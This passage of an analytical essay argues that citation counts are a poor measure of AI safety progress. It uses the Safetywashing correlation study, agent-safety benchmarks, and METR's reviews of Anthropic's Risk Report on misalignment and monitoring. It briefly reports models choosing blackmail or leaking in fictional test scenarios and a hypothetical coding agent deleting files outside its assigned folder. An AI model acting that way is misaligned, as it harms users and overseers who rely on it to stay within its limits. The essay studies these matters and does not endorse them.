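|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find failures) | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | 398 | 457 |
| Monitoring | 18 | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 55 |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 2 | 9 |
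| Risks from biology | 1 | 3 |

The two columns differ partly because they cover different conferences and years. The classifiers also had to choose one main topic for papers that could fit several, so the smaller numbers are uncertain.

A founding work on interpretability could gain at most 761 citations from Silva and Oduro's interpretability papers, while one on scheming could gain at most 14 from their scheming papers. The most-cited safety papers will therefore be mostly about interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training, even if the research on scheming turns out to matter more.

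### From citations to safer systems

Someone who treats a high citation count as evidence of safety progress is relying on four premises:

1. Researchers who cite a paper also apply it.
2. What they make with it reaches AI systems that people use.
3. Those systems become safer as a result.
4. Papers with more citations do more of this than papers with fewer.

Researchers often cite work without applying it. In the foundation-model study, about 64% of the papers that cited a model in 2024 mentioned it only as background. Safety papers may differ, but there is no obvious reason why people would apply them more often.

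A handful of companies train the models that most people use, so whether a safety technique reaches most users depends on them. A technique can appear in hundreds of academic papers without any of those companies adopting it. A company can also adopt a technique without saying so publicly, and then the paper that introduced it gains no citation.

A technique may be used in every major product without making them safer. Learning from human feedback is the hardest case to judge. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This can teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the chatbot better at following instructions, and so more useful and easier to sell. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence.

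Supporters are often right that following instructions better makes a system safer, since a system that misunderstands its instructions can be dangerous. But by the same reasoning, almost any gain in accuracy would count as safety progress. The 13,000 citations to OpenAI's paper come from people who wanted a safer model and people who wanted a better product, and the total doesn't show how many had each aim.

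### When a safety score measures capability

Many researchers use benchmarks to show that a technique made a model safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether these benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning.
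2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the single weighting of the benchmarks that captures the most variation between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
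|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | resists attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

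About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. (For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68.) A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher score on TruthfulQA and present it as safety progress, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Ren and colleagues' results don't show that techniques tested on these benchmarks are useless, because a researcher can measure one model with and without a technique and credit the technique with the difference. Ren and colleagues reply that this convention is weak. For example, early research on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

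The 26 chat models are now old, but newer work supports the general concern while complicating the details. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One was R-Judge, which tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of an agent's actions. Its main score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. Whether a benchmark appears to measure general capability can therefore depend on which score a paper reports.

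R-Judge's main score is the F1 score for the "unsafe" label, the same kind of score that Bezerra and Amancio used for citation classifiers. A program that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe record. If the share of unsafe records is *π*, it scores

*F1* = 2*π* / (1 + *π*)

In R-Judge, *π* is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69 without reading anything. Five of the 21 real models scored lower. Other benchmarks ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless records. It may have looked safe on AgentHarm partly because it failed at the tasks.

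Greater capability can also make a model less safe. Wang and colleagues found that models with higher scores on knowledge tests were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence, from several of the 40 benchmarks it covers, that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that GPT-5 may rate worse than GPT-2 because it can help design a weapon and GPT-2 cannot.

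Benchmarks collect many citations because papers that report a score on one usually cite it. A safety benchmark would be cited just as often if it actually measured capability.

### A famous benchmark and an obscure fix

The last premise, that papers with more citations bring more safety, fails in a hypothetical case. Paper A introduces a benchmark of harmful requests that a safe chatbot should refuse. In five years it receives 2,000 citations, 1,300 as background and 700 from papers that report scores on the benchmark. Scores rise from 60% to 95%, but they rise with model size, whether or not the developer worked on safety. No developer changes a product because of the benchmark.

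Paper B shows that a coding agent sometimes deletes files outside its assigned folder after a command fails, and describes a check that prevents most of these deletions. It gets 12 citations. A major laboratory adds the check to an agent that carries out 50 million tasks a day, and these deletions fall from 20 per million tasks to 2, which is 900 fewer a day.

Paper A has 167 times as many citations as paper B, but only paper B made a system safer. Better ways of detecting harm are safety progress too, even if no product changes, so paper A would also count if its benchmark separated safe models from merely capable ones. Such a benchmark might expose a hundred flaws like the one described in paper B, and deserve paper A's 2,000 citations.

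Paper B's contribution also depends on what the laboratory would have done without it. If the laboratory's engineers were about to find the bug themselves, the paper prevented a few days of deletions rather than years. Only the laboratory can know how soon they would have found it, and it can't be inferred from either paper's citation count.

### What evaluators look at instead

People who assess the safety of a particular system look at the system and its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that the company's models cause serious harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Its argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of catastrophe. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with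 training designed to produce misalignment, and tests of how well automated monitoring works.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for the evaluator METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also saw evidence that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

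If they are right, alignment training was not the main reason these models posed little danger in mid-2026, although it is one of the largest topics in the conference literature. Hidden capabilities, monitoring and containment are central to Anthropic's argument, but conferences publish only a few papers on each. A reader who judged progress by citations would see a large and growing alignment literature and miss the weaknesses that concerned the reviewers.

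A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered a different risk, AI systems that speed up AI research. The evaluators saw a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

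This kind of evidence also has problems. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it made no redactions. Both reviews cover a single company at one point in time and rely on the judgement of a few people.
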